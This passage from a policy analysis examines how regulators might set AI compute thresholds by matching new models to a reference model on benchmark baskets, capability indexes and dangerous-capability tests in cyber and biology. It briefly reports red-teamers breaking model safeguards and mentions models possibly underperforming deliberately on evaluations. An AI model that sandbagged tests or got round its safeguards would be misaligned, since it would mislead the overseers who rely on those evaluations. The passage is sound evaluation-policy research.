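Qwen's advantage in mathematics outweighs its deficits in general knowledge and programming, but the total does not show this unevenness. The constant of 5.25 applies to both models, so it cancels out. Only the relative sizes of the multipliers can affect whether one model matches another.

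To save money, a developer could stop testing early if its model was clearly too weak. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would be exempt without further tests. The developer would test any other model on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent, and run the remaining tests only if the model passed. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer these percentages as illustrations. In their sample, the first step alone would exempt 19 of the 33 models, and none of those 19 matches GPT-4o on the full calculation. The second step needs clearer wording on whether a model must fail one test or both to be exempt. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 35.9 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45.2 percent on MATH-level-5, so it would be exempt if failing one test were enough, but would otherwise go on to the last step.

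Every six months, the regulator would review the tests, the instructions for running them and the score a model needs to count as high-impact. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that score to rise as the most advanced models improve. A regulator with a fixed reference model would instead keep that model and run it on any new tests.

### Observational scaling laws

The method comes from research on scaling laws rather than regulation. Researchers usually derive scaling laws by training a series of models, which is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 public base models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, such as Meta's Llama 2. It applied principal component analysis to the models' scores on eight common benchmarks. The first component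 explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97 percent. The second component mostly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third programming.

Within each family, the first component rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict results on harder tests. For example, they used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how GPT-4 would do on tasks that require acting as an agent.

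This is the best evidence that a basket score rises with compute, as calibration requires. But the 80 percent figure partly reflects how varied the sample is. When a table includes both very small and very large models, most of the variation is between weak and strong models. Models close to a threshold have similar overall ability, so differences in particular skills account for more of the variation among them.

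### Weights that depend on the other models

The results of principal component analysis depend on which models are in the table, so a model's legal status could depend on which other models the regulator tested. Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much their ranking changed when they altered the data. Removing one of the four tests reversed the order of 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs formed by their 33 models. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result reversed 9 pairs. Removing 20 randomly chosen models had an even smaller effect. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical use.

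That conclusion is sound for the ranking as a whole, where most pairs of models are far apart, but a matching rule depends on the models closest to the reference. Noise of 2.5 points on each test typically moves a model's score by 0.13, which is more than Qwen2.5-72B's lead over GPT-4o.

Removing models at random also leaves the mix of weak and strong models roughly unchanged, while in reality weak models drop out of use and stronger ones replace them. Repeating the analysis on only the 17 models with above-average scores gives very different multipliers.

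| Test | Multiplier from all 33 models | Multiplier from the 17 strongest |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 8.2 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 4.8 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 3.2 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 8.9 |

All the multipliers rise because the 17 models are more alike, but HumanEval's goes from the smallest to the largest. The strong models all did well on HumanEval, so its standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining differences. With the new multipliers, Qwen2.5-72B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash no longer match GPT-4o, although none of the three models has changed. Setting weights this way can make a test count for more as it approaches saturation.

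The objection therefore applies to weights that a regulator recalculates from each new set of models, but not to weights it fixes. Hobbhahn and colleagues also describe a simplified version in which every test runs from 0 to 1 and the regulator may choose the weights. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 63.8 percent, Qwen2.5-72B 64.7 percent and Gemini 1.5 Flash 66.4 percent, and later models cannot change that comparison. The original analysis gave nearly equal weights, so a regulator would lose little by fixing them. It would, however, have to defend them as its own judgement of which skills matter.

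Errors in the table are a separate problem. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. The table also gives Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, 73.3 percent on MATH-level-5, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. The Llama score is almost certainly a mistake. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table as a proof of concept and say that a real one would need much more rigour.

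### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a result for nearly every model on every test. Ruan and colleagues had to fill in missing values for less than one percent of their table. Keeping a table that complete becomes impractical over several years, because developers stop running old tests and nobody runs new ones on every old model. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

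They used a simple form of item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It assumes that a model's expected result depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. (In the other formulas, C stands for training compute.) A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Scores from models that took several tests show how hard those tests are relative to one another, which puts models with no test in common on the same scale.

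Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two tests the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A score of 72 percent on ARC-AGI and a score of 59 percent on WeirdML both correspond to an estimated capability of about 150. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and 35 more on WeirdML. WeirdML can therefore distinguish models over a wider range of capability, but it separates models of similar capability less sharply.

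The Epoch Capabilities Index is the continuously updated version of this work. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the index's switch to Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model as well as a single estimate. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures every other model against those two. A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10 and 90 percent to get a score.

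| Model | Release | Index | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | August 2024 | 129.1 | 124.1 to 130.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 147.5 to 151.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's AECI, the index that Kaplan compared with loss, uses the same method and adds results from the company's internal benchmarks (*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*).

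Under item response theory, a model's score still depends on other models. Epoch AI warns that the score may shift slightly when new models and tests are added, even if the model's own results stay the same. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A regulator could fix the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes for a set period and estimate only the capability of each new model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a similar method, which Epoch AI uses for its separate indexes of mathematics and software engineering.

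Whether a model matches the reference still depends on which tests are in the basket. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. If Fable 5.1 were the reference model, GPT-6 Astra would match it on a general basket but not on a basket of software tests.

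### From a basket score to a compute threshold

Calibration needs an amount of compute, whereas classification needs only a yes or no. Ruan and colleagues used Llama 2 as a reference family to get this amount. They fitted a line relating Llama 2's scores to the logarithm of its training compute, then used the line to calculate how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to equal any other model. This amount is the other model's effective compute, with the basket as the measure and Llama 2 as the older method.

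A regulator needs the same calculation for the new method. Suppose the method produces a model with score S_N from training compute C_N, and the reference model's score is S_R. If scores rise by k each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), the threshold is:

T = C_N × e^(−(S_N − S_R)/k)

Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 on their original scale, where GPT-4o scored 1.77 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP and a new method to train a model that scores 1.97. With GPT-4o as the reference, the gap is 0.20, and the threshold is 10^25 × e^(−0.20/0.168), or about 3.0×10^24 FLOP.

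The value of k is uncertain. Ho and colleagues could measure it in only three families of Llama models, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. In the example, the highest k would give a threshold of 3.7×10^24 FLOP and the lowest 1.9×10^24. If the new model were 0.50 ahead of the reference instead of 0.20, the highest threshold would be more than five times the lowest. A regulator should therefore calibrate with a model whose score is close to the reference, for the same reason that Magic trained models on both sides of the loss it wanted to match. The formula also assumes that k is the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

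The same uncertainty affects their estimate of progress. They found that the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year, but estimates across the three families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold drop a year.

The reference model's own score is uncertain too. GPT-4o's interval is 6.6 points wide. Epoch AI gives Llama 2-7B an index value of 98.4 and Llama 2-70B a value of 113.6. Meta trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about ten times as much compute for a gain of about 15 points. The Llama 3.1 family gained about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At those rates, 6.6 points corresponds to a 2.7- to 6.7-fold difference in compute. Some of that uncertainty would cancel out if the two models being compared were run on the same tests under the same conditions.

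The index also shows why a matching rule needs a margin. Qwen2.5-72B has a value of 129.07, GPT-4o 129.05 and Llama 3.1-405B 128.97. Under a rule with no margin, Qwen2.5-72B would match GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B would miss by 0.08 points, a difference too small to be meaningful. In the Joint Research Centre example, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4o are much further apart, at 0.52 and 0.99. A margin of one index point would count Llama 3.1-405B as a match and lower the threshold by 14 to 25 percent. With the Bayesian version, a regulator could instead count a match when the probability that a model is as capable as the reference reaches a set level, such as 50 percent.

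### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Saturation makes the conversion to compute unreliable because the curve in item response theory flattens near the top. On a test like ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, going from 50 to 51 percent implies a capability gain of 0.2 points, while going from 98 to 99 percent implies a gain of 3.3 points. At the rates for the two Llama families, one extra percentage point at the top would change the compute estimate by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6, compared with a few percent in the middle. A handful of ambiguous or wrongly marked questions could therefore determine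 the threshold.

The formula gives no finite capability for a score of 100 percent, so Epoch AI treats a perfect result as 99.9 percent. On the ARC-AGI curve alone, that cap corresponds to a capability of 178, while a cap of 99 percent would correspond to 167. Other results reduce the effect in the full index, but LessWrong contributor Tim H (2026) noted in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of cap still affects the index.

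A weighted average such as the Joint Research Centre score has a different problem, because it can't exceed 4.90, the score of a model that answers every question correctly. Suppose the reference model gets 98 percent on all four tests. A new method might reach 98 percent with far less compute than it would need to equal the reference on harder problems. The regulator would then record a match at that lower amount of compute and set the threshold too low.

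At least two of the six tests in the 2025 basket, HumanEval and MATH-level-5, are now saturated for the leading models. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated and that MMLU-Pro was close. In their table, OpenAI's o3-mini, which has an index value of 141.5, about 32 points below the November 2026 record, scored 97.0 percent on HumanEval and 95.2 percent on MATH-level-5. Even if both tests had a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, Claude Fable 5.2 should score above 99.5 percent on each, and Claude Fable 5.1 above 99 percent. The same calculation gives Fable 5.2 about 98 percent on MMLU-Pro and 96 percent on GPQA-diamond. The second score may be close to the practical maximum, since some GPQA-diamond questions may be unanswerable or have wrong answers in the key. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that some benchmarks contain many errors, which puts their real ceiling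 below 100 percent. The worked example did not include the two agent tests, so scores on them can't be estimated this way.

These tests are still usable for a regulator with an older reference model. GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, 43.9 percent on GPQA-diamond and 47.6 percent on MATH-level-5, all in the range where the curve is steep. To calibrate against GPT-4o, the regulator needs to find the smallest training run that reaches those scores, and it doesn't matter that much larger models get nearly everything right. Switching to harder tests could make the comparison worse, because GPT-4o might score close to zero, where the curve is as flat as it is at the top. The regulator should choose tests on which the reference model scores in the middle of the range, and keep them as long as that model remains the reference, provided it can control contamination. A regulator that named Claude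 Fable 5.2 as its reference would need a new basket from the start.

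## Matching on dangerous capabilities

Held-out loss and benchmark baskets measure general ability, but governments set compute thresholds because some models might help cause serious harm. The case for matching on dangerous capabilities is that testing whether a model can build a cyberattack, or guide someone through making a virus, measures that risk most directly. On this view, two models are equivalent if they could do comparable harm, whatever their general scores.

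Suppose a new method uses better mathematics data to reach the reference model's basket score with a fifth of the compute, but adds nothing in hacking or virology. A threshold tied to the basket would fall to a fifth of its level and cover developers whose models are less dangerous than the reference model, while a threshold tied to dangerous capabilities would not change. If the method instead helped mainly with hacking, only the dangerous-capability threshold would fall.

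Under classification, developers also benefit from taking precautions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful sources from the training data can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving benign ones. A developer that did this could show that its model fell short of the reference model's dangerous capabilities. Under calibration, it would gain no such benefit, because every developer faces the same threshold.

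### What each kind of evaluation yields

Question sets are the cheapest tests of dangerous capabilities. UK AISI has private sets in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry, and by 2025 the best models did up to 60 percent better than the experts. Two models are easy to compare on the same questions. With 280 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about three percentage points.

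Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and in a cyber range it must work through a simulated network. Testers can record the share of tasks solved, the number of steps completed, or the length of task the model finishes reliably, measured by how long an expert would take. The results can be compared if every model gets the same tools and budget. UK AISI therefore limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, although it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

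In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model or break its safeguards (its trained refusals and any filters around it). UK AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to find an attack that worked on a wide range of harmful biology requests to one model, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Those times compare the models' safeguards rather than their abilities. They also depend on the testers' skill and on which attacks are already public, as the 10-minute attack was. Red-teaming is therefore poorly suited to showing that two models are equal, though it is good at finding a problem in one model.

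Human uplift trials randomly assign people to work on a task with or without a model and compare how many succeed. They come closest to measuring harm, because they test whether people can use the model's help. To compare two models, a regulator would give one group the reference model and another the new one.

Companies' safety policies mostly use such results to decide whether a model has passed a fixed level. A matching rule must place both models on the same scale, so question sets and agent tasks suit it better.

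### Comparisons with named models

OpenAI has used its own model o3 as a reference. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), it fine-tuned gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with o3 and other models. The tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was itself below the "High" level of biological capability in OpenAI's safety policy. This comparison is easier than estimating how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, because the developer has already judged the reference.

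The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, regularly compares Chinese models with American ones. According to GovConExec, CAISI's 2025 evaluation ran three DeepSeek models and four American models on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains, one of them cyber. CAISI (2026) combined the results using a form of item response theory in which all tasks have the same slope, on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 749, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 95 percent margins are 28 points for V4 Pro and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so the 51-point gap between the two models is within their combined margin of about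 54. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be similar to GPT-5, which was eight months older. Those two models also have nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's index, at 149 and 150.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates cyber capability separately from overall capability. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, was similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capability. Some of the scores follow, in percent, with the three mathematics contests averaged.

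| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Mathematics contests | 97.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (capture the flag) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known browser flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

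GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on science and mathematics, but its score on ExploitBench is little more than half as high. Even within cyber, whether two models match can depend on the test. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are 16 points apart on ExploitBench, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the British institute found them roughly level on its own suite of 95 capture-the-flag tasks.

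The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But it never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. GLM-5.2 had scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report, so a regulator should test the reference model and the new model together, in the same set-up, rather than rely on an old score for either.

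One weakness of the cyber ranges is that models are tested on few attempts. UK AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. There is a more than one-in-three chance that two equally able models with nine successes between them would differ by at least that much. The way successes are counted also matters. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. Such a count rises with the number of attempts, so it is only comparable between models that had the same number.

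Cyber ranges can also become saturated. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models completed Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the other two, but it can't be used to determine whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra.

Most of these comparisons could be used directly to classify models, but calibrating a threshold also requires the matching model's training compute. Magic estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with 9.7×10^24 FLOP. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. If a regulator had chosen a leading closed model from seven months before V4 Pro as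 its reference and measured matching with these cyber tests, the threshold could have been no higher than Magic's estimate for V4 Pro.

### What an uplift trial can establish

The largest public trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory shows how uncertain this kind of evidence is. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with the developers' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

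Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial, which tests whether there is enough evidence that one group did better. A negative result can mean that the groups are equal or that the trial was too small to tell. They planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To show equivalence, a regulator must choose a margin in advance, and the whole confidence interval must lie inside it. An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 would not fit inside any margin strict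 enough to be useful.

Confirming that two models are equivalent takes many participants. Suppose 6 percent of people succeed with either model, and the regulator wants an 80 percent chance of confirming equivalence at the usual 5 percent error rate. If it accepts any ratio of success rates between one half and two, it needs about 560 people in each group. If it accepts only ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, it needs about 5,400 in each group.

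An easier task gives more information per person. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeded. With a success rate of 60 percent, the stricter margin would require about 230 people in each group instead of 5,400. But growing cells is a much smaller step towards a weapon than completing the whole sequence. The difference between the groups on this task was not statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was among those who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). Before the trial, a matching rule would have to specify choices such as which participants to count.

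Hong and colleagues later pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), which suggests a modest benefit. The result for written work is stronger and more precise. UK AISI found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used the internet alone. Two models could match in how well they help people write protocols and still differ in how much they help with lab work.

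Trials are also slow. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the eight weeks, and participants in the AI group began using them. The results appeared six months after the last session and cover models that are now well over a year old. A trial can help check whether a cheaper test predicts real assistance, but a regulator that resets its threshold every six months couldn't run one for each reset.

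### How closely danger follows general capability

If dangerous capabilities always rose with general ability, a regulator could use a basket of general benchmarks and skip the more difficult tests of dangerous capabilities. Evidence from cybersecurity gives some support for this link. The Decoder reports that the British institute sees the hacking skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

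Time lags between open-weight and closed models also support it, because they are similar in general capability and in cyber. UK AISI cites outside data that put the general lag at four to eight months in late 2025, and its own 2026 estimate for cyber is four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap for GLM-5.3 on an Epoch AI index of cyber benchmarks. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in overall capability and four in cyber. If Ho's central rate of tenfold a year is right, that two-month difference corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in training compute from better methods alone. Growth in the size of training runs would add to it. A safety margin could absorb this error.

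However, these are averages over many tests and models, and the table of CAISI's results shows that whether two models match depends heavily on which tests are in the basket. On a basket of GPQA-diamond and the mathematics contests, GLM-5.2 would match Opus 4.8 despite the large gap between them in hacking. PortBench contains no hacking but ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench. Long programming tasks seem to require the same skills as building exploits, while the exam questions are now too easy to separate the models. PortBench is still an imperfect substitute for a hacking test, since GPT-5.5 is within about two points of Mythos Preview on PortBench but far behind it on ExploitBench.

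The evidence is thinner for biology. The British institute's published results mostly follow the best model at each date, and its trends report says it isn't meant to compare particular models. Scores on general science and on private biology questions rose over the same two years, which could mean that the two abilities are closely linked or only that models improved at everything. To tell which, a regulator would need separate biology results for many models of similar general ability. A basket with hard software tasks is a reasonable substitute for cyber tests between resets, but until someone publishes such a comparison, there is no similar basis for leaving out biology tests.

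### Refusals and undetected ability

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. If refusals lower the new model's score, the regulator will overlook a match and set the threshold too high. If they lower the reference model's score, weaker models will appear to match it and the threshold will be too low. CAISI therefore tested the American models' capabilities with their outer safeguards disabled, though the refusals trained into each model remained. GLM-5.2 never refused in a check on ten exploit-building tasks.

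A compute threshold should rest on what models can do without safeguards. Safeguards limit the harm that users can do, but UK AISI found attacks that defeated those of every system it tested, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its refusals. Safeguards also have little to do with training compute. Across the models in one public competition, GPQA scores explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. A regulator therefore needs the legal power to make developers provide versions of their models without safeguards.

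Tests also can't prove that a model lacks a capability, because testers may have used poor prompts or too few tokens, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Comparison with a reference model reduces this problem, since a regulator only has to show that one model does as well as the other under the same conditions, not that either is harmless. Weaknesses in the test then partly cancel out, but not fully if one model gains more from better conditions. UK AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a new model that equals an older reference under a tight token limit may be more dangerous than the reference.

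### Cost and secrecy

Uplift trials are the expensive part of this testing. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, averaging 37 sessions each. Agent tasks cost much closer to the $1,000 limit that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested for each test in their basket. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens each would cost at most about $3,500 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's highest price per token, though more with a pricier model. Building a new range takes experts far longer than running one. Calibration keeps the total cost down because the regulator only has to test the reference model and the few models that might set the new threshold.

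Keeping test tasks secret may be unfair to developers. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so a developer could be subject to a threshold based on questions it isn't allowed to see. Publishing the tasks would be worse, because it could help attackers and let developers train on the answers. A regulator could instead publish the scoring method, the scores and their margins, and let cleared outside experts inspect the tasks.

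Private tests can also correct for a developer's choice of favourable benchmarks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included two that were not public. It found V4 Pro similar in capability to a model that was eight months old.

### Unknown threats and the dual trigger

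Dangerous-capability tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought to test for, so Al Ramiah and colleagues reject them as the main trigger for a pause. Coverage is narrow even for known threats. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern one component of one browser. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and its designers planted a route for the attacker to find. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes cyber testing as fairly mature, but tests of harmful manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage.

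Vanschoren, who also worked on the Joint Research Centre's basket proposal, recommends combining the two measures in a "dual-trigger" framework for the AI Act. General benchmarks would identify models with high potential impact, and safety benchmarks would identify models that are prone to particular harms even if they are not among the strongest overall. Both the study and the basket proposal are outside advice to the Commission. The study sets no numerical thresholds and leaves them to an expert group.

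Vanschoren suggests two tiers of testing to limit the cost. Every general-purpose model would take a basket of benchmarks and some inexpensive tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceeded a minimum level of general capability, or were intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would also take detailed tests in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattack. Models that stayed below the minimum and showed no warning signs would generally be exempt.

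The proposal is about classification, and a regulator would have to change it before using it for calibration. Many safety benchmarks measure propensity, or how readily a model produces harmful output, which a developer can alter by retraining refusals with little compute. For calibration, the second trigger should test what a model can do with its safeguards off. The regulator would calculate one threshold from the basket and another from the dangerous-capability tests, and apply the lower one. The basket would cover untested dangers that rise with general ability, and the tests would cover training methods that improve hacking or virology skills faster than other abilities.

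A model with modest general scores but unusual skill in virology could pass Vanschoren's first tier without taking any biology test, unless its developer had designed it for a sensitive field. Adding short question sets on biology and cyberattacks to that tier would close much of this gap with little extra testing.

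## When a model is better at some things and worse at others

GLM-5.2 is slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8 at science and mathematics but much worse at hacking, so whether it counts as a match depends on how the matching rule weights these areas.

### Why some pairs of models have no ranking

A model's capability profile is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. One model's profile dominates another's if the model scores at least as high on every test and higher on at least one. Dominance is only a partial ordering because it leaves some pairs unranked, such as when one model leads in coding and the other in biology.

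As a regulator adds tests, it becomes more common for two models to each lead on some of them. Suppose two models have similar overall ability, and each is equally likely to lead on any given test, regardless of the results on the other tests. With n tests, the chance that one model leads on all of them is 2 × (1/2)^n, which is 25 percent for three tests and about 3 percent for six. A much stronger model will usually lead on every test, but a matching rule has to deal with models close to the reference.

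### Four matching rules

In this invented example, the reference model took 10^26 FLOP to train and scores 60 in each of coding, mathematics and biology. A new method uses 10^25 FLOP to produce a model that scores 80 in coding, 70 in mathematics and 40 in biology. Each of the new method's scores rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

| To match, a model must be at least equal to the reference | Does the new model match? | Calibrated threshold |
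|---|---|---|
| on any test | Yes, in coding and mathematics | 10^24 FLOP |
| on the average | Yes, with 63.3 | 6.8×10^24 FLOP |
| on an average that gives biology half the weight | No, with 57.5 | 1.3×10^25 FLOP |
| on every test | No, because of biology | 10^26 FLOP |

The new model scores 20 points above the reference model in coding, so the new method could match the reference there with a tenth of the compute the new model used. That is the threshold under the "any" rule. Under the "every" rule, the method must gain 20 points in biology, which takes ten times the compute the new model used. The reference model used the same amount, so the threshold does not fall.

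Whatever the scores, the "any" rule never gives a higher threshold than a weighted average does, and the "every" rule never gives a lower one. This is because a model that matches the reference on every test also matches it on any weighted average, and a model that matches it on a weighted average must match it on at least one test. Adding a test to the basket never raises the threshold under "any" and never lowers it under "every".

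Either rule can let a single test decide the result. Under "any", a small model trained only for coding could lower the threshold for everyone. Under "every", a method that greatly reduces the compute needed for hacking would leave the threshold unchanged if it did not do the same for translation, for example.

An average avoids both problems, but its result depends on the weights. The new model matches if biology gets less than about 43 percent of the weight and coding and mathematics split the rest equally. It would therefore match under near-equal weights, like those in the Joint Research Centre's GPT-4o example. An average also treats a point in coding as worth a fixed number of points in biology, although the tests may differ in difficulty.

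### Averages and pass marks

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compared several such rules on real models in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Joint Research Centre. They were assessing whether a model is general enough to count as general-purpose AI under the AI Act, so they measured models against a fixed level of ability instead of a reference model, but they also had to combine uneven scores.

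Researchers measured 15 models on four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They reject simple averages of test scores because tests differ in difficulty. Instead, they use a language model to rate how much of each ability a question demands. A model's level on an ability is the demand at which it answers half the questions correctly.

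Burden and colleagues then combined the levels using the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, which penalises low scores somewhat, and the harmonic mean, which penalises them more. Whichever mean is used, eight of the 15 models reach a level of 3.5, four reach 4.0 and one reaches 4.5. Raising the threshold by half a level therefore at least halved the number of models that qualified. Burden and colleagues also tried requiring a minimum level in a certain number of abilities, and found that a small change in that number could change whether several models qualified. They suggest three out of four as one possibility, because even the best models have occasional blind spots.

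The three means agreed because the models' profiles were fairly even. For the invented profile of 80, 70 and 40, the arithmetic mean is 63.3, the geometric mean is 60.7 and the harmonic mean is 57.9, so the model would match on the first two but not on the third. The four abilities Burden and colleagues measured are much broader than hacking or virology, so a regulator that includes either in its basket should expect more uneven profiles than they found.

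A margin would matter here too. Burden and colleagues mention GPT-4o as an example of a model that a threshold of 4.0 would capture, but its averages in their table are between 3.84 and 3.90.

### Distances between profiles

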